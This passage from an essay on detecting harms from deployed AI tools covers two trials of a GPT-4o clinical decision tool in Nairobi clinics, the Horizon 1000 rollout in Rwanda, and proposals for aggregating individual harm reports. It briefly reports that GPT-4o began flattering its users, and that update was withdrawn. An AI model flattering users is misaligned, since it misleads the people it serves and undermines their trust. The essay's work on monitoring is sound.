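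Surveys can reach some of these people. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. Such a survey covers chatbots from every company, including companies that publish nothing. This one measured use rather than harm, but researchers could also ask a random sample of households in an early market about losses and injuries, whether or not anyone in the household uses the product.

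Partner organizations can act as sentinel sites, as the 18 hospitals did for the malaria vaccine. A crisis hotline could ask every caller whether they had discussed their problem with a chatbot, and a bank could record how each fraud victim was contacted. Partners need to ask everyone the same questions, because otherwise staff will ask mainly when they already suspect a chatbot. They also need to collect the same data in a comparison area.

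### Watching an AI tool in Nairobi clinics

The most thorough example of such monitoring comes from Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinical officer's notes for mistakes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

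A patient can hardly complain about a tool like this. The screen faces the clinical officer, and a patient who gets the wrong medicine won't know whether the officer or the software made the mistake.

From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers in 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in the background and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered 39,849 visits.

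Comparing the two groups soon revealed a problem. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so officers who could see the alerts did hardly better than those who couldn't. Penda's staff then watched officers at work and found that the system was often too slow to give advice in time. After Penda sped it up and coached the officers, unresolved alerts fell to about 20% of visits in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. No patient could have reported this problem, and Penda would have struggled to see it without a comparison group.

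Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. During the main part of the study, the officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Some of the improvement may reflect better notes, because the tool encouraged officers to write more. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, so it had an interest in the result.

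The ratings also give reason not to trust an automated all-clear. Doctors found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final signal for treatment was green. The exact figure is uncertain because pairs of doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error, but a green signal clearly did not mean that the treatment was right.

#### Twelve reports and two deaths

Any member of Penda's staff can file a patient safety report. Staff filed 12 during the study, seven about patients whose officers had the tool and five about patients whose officers did not. The raters found treatment errors in roughly half of the visits they checked. Most of those errors probably did little damage, but almost none led to a report, even though Penda has an unusually strong safety programme.

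The reports included two deaths. In one, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when officers could not reliably see the red alerts, and nobody knows whether this officer saw them. Someone reading only the model's output would have seen good advice and missed the death, which appeared only in the clinic's records.

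The other patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw an officer without the tool. The silent version had raised several red alerts that the officer could not see. Reviewers thought following the alerts might have prevented both deaths. A company that monitors silently therefore needs to decide in advance when a warning is serious enough to show to someone. Showing the most urgent alerts could save a life, although it would weaken the comparison.

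The reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. This is weak evidence that it never did, because staff would have had to notice the harm and file a report.

#### What patients said on the phone

Penda's staff telephoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 61% did not answer. Among those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it. The difference could easily be due to chance. The unanswered calls are a bigger problem, because a patient who has gone into hospital or died is less likely to answer.

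A company that treated a lack of repeat visits as a sign of good care would also have drawn the wrong conclusion. Among patients who had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% later went to another pharmacy or clinic, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were content when they got the medicine they expected, whether or not they needed it.

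### A trial that found nearly everyone

A second study in Penda's clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had far better follow-up. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and again assigned the tool to clinical officers at random. Research staff phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and called daily if nobody answered. They lost track of only about 1% of patients.

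The trial excluded people who did not want calls, which explains part of the improvement. But the city and clinics were much the same, so persistence and a dedicated staff must also have helped. A company that gets few answers in an early market should not assume that it cannot reach people there.

The main outcome was treatment failure, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or dying. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% of the others. However, the groups had different mixes of clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinical officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). This range includes no effect, so the tool may have helped, but the trial could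 not establish that it did.

The researchers recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, a rate of 34 events per 10,000 patients. In the earlier study, staff filed 3 safety reports of any kind per 10,000 visits. The two rates are not directly comparable because the trial counted every hospital stay and death, whatever the cause. Still, the trial gave reviewers many more serious cases to examine, and they judged that the tool had caused none of them.

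About 4,700 patients in the final analysis had seen an officer with the tool. By the rule of three, the tool could still cause a serious event in up to about one visit in 1,600. Penda's clinics handle 400,000 visits a year, so that could mean as many as 250 serious events annually. Agweyu and colleagues say the trial was too small to show that the tool was free of rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in hospital stays and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

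A panel of six family doctors practising in Kenya also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged 918 mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The phone calls would not have revealed this bad advice if the officer ignored it or the patient recovered anyway. The same advice could eventually hurt someone if the tool were used with more patients, so reviewing the logs and following the patients detected different problems.

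The trial also had an independent safety board that could recommend suspending it. The researchers had to report serious events to the board within 48 hours of learning of them. This oversight was particularly valuable because Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit. Outside a trial, there may be no regulator expecting reports about the tool.

### From Nairobi to a thousand clinics

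OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) then announced a much larger rollout, a pilot with the Gates Foundation to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. The partners committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) reported that the pilot would start in Rwanda, followed by Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. According to iAfrica, the Rwandan stage covers more than 50 clinics.

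This is a riskier kind of staged regional rollout, because a mistake can injure a patient who doesn't know that AI played a part. OpenAI promised to learn "openly along the way" and to measure success by what improves care, but the announcement included no plan for finding injuries and didn't specify any result that would delay the launch in the next country. The programme may have arrangements that the partners did not describe, and national health ministries may add their own.

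About 75% of Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). Audace Niyonkuru, who heads the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, warned in the article that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be "a serious barrier to effective care". Such tools would also be harder to monitor. If a nurse hears "my chest feels heavy" in Kinyarwanda and types "tired" in English, the log contains a sensible answer about tiredness and no record of the chest symptom.

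PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a safer test in Rwanda, which would assess how well models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude answer health questions in Kinyarwanda. An expert panel would judge the answers, and health workers would never see them, so a bad answer could not affect a patient. Such a study can measure the quality of advice before a launch, but not how health workers will use it on the job.

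Horizon 1000 could also be large enough to answer the question that the Nairobi trial could not. Penda's 16 clinics each see about 25,000 patients a year. If Rwanda's 50 clinics were equally busy, they would see 100,000 patients in about a month, or in about five months at a fifth of that rate. For that, the partners would have to introduce the tool in a random half of the clinics first, or give it to a random half of the staff, and follow up patients in both halves.

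There is money for such work. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) announced a separate initiative, EVAH, to evaluate AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries. An opinion article on allAfrica proposes combining Rwanda's existing resources, including district-level reviews and community feedback, with a small national review group in the health ministry. Local staff would probably hear about problems sooner than an office in California. But if the ministry also promotes the tool, someone outside it should be able to see the results too.

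### Adding up individual reports

Reviewing conversations and following up with patients work best when a company has some idea of what could go wrong. Dai and colleagues argue that people who use AI, or live with its effects, will notice other problems. They propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people submit reports about a specific AI system and an administrator looks for patterns across them. The administrator also decides what result would lead to action, such as restoring an earlier version.

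This method would collect reports of ordinary experiences with one system, unlike an incident database, which collects news about many. Together, the reports could reveal a pattern that no single person can see, such as a bank's program disproportionately refusing financially healthy applicants from one group.

The US vaccine reporting system shows the value of analysing reports together. In the early months of COVID-19 vaccination, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the combined reports helped show that the raised risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that comparing groups from the start would have revealed this sooner. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. This can help the person who complained without revealing that thousands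 of others have the same problem.

When GPT-4o began flattering its users, people did a rough version of this work by sharing the most striking examples on social media. But a fault that affects only a few people, or is hard to show in an entertaining screenshot, may never spread. Dai and colleagues point to Reddit posts about people who developed spiritual delusions during long exchanges with ChatGPT. Those stories reached national magazines but did not lead to a change as quick and public as the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update.

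#### Would it work where few people report?

Combining reports cannot make up for missing ones, and uneven reporting could even make the group harmed at a higher rate look safer. Suppose a tutoring app has 100,000 pupils, 20,000 of whom speak a minority language. The app misleads 2% of the minority-language pupils (400) and 1% of the others (800). If 1% of the misled minority-language pupils report the problem and 10% of the other misled pupils do, the administrator receives 4 reports from the first group and 80 from the second. Minority-language pupils are 20% of all pupils and a third of those misled, but they send only about 5% of the reports, so the app appears to serve them unusually well.

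Dai and colleagues recognise that groups report at different rates, and one method they describe includes an assumption about how large the difference could be. In this example, an administrator who allowed for a tenfold difference would treat the 4 reports as possibly equivalent to 40. That would mean a harm rate twice that of the other pupils, so the administrator could no longer conclude that the app was safe for this group. The 4 reports would not prove that the app was harmful either, but they would be a reason to interview pupils.

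Besides offering a report button, the administrator could accept reports from relatives, who may notice a growing delusion before the user does. A hospital or school can also collect reports from its own staff. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that used clinicians' feedback to find errors in an AI tool for writing medical notes. Clinicians can report a wrong medicine even if the patient never sees the notes. As a customer, the hospital also has some power over the supplier.

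It also matters who runs the system for finding harm. The developer can check a report against its logs and withdraw a faulty version the same day, but it can also ignore or hide what it finds. A charity might win the trust of people who would never write to the company, though many such projects close when their funding ends. A charity also cannot change the product, so it relies on newspapers and courts to put pressure on the developer. Newspapers and courts are often weak in the markets where people struggle to complain.
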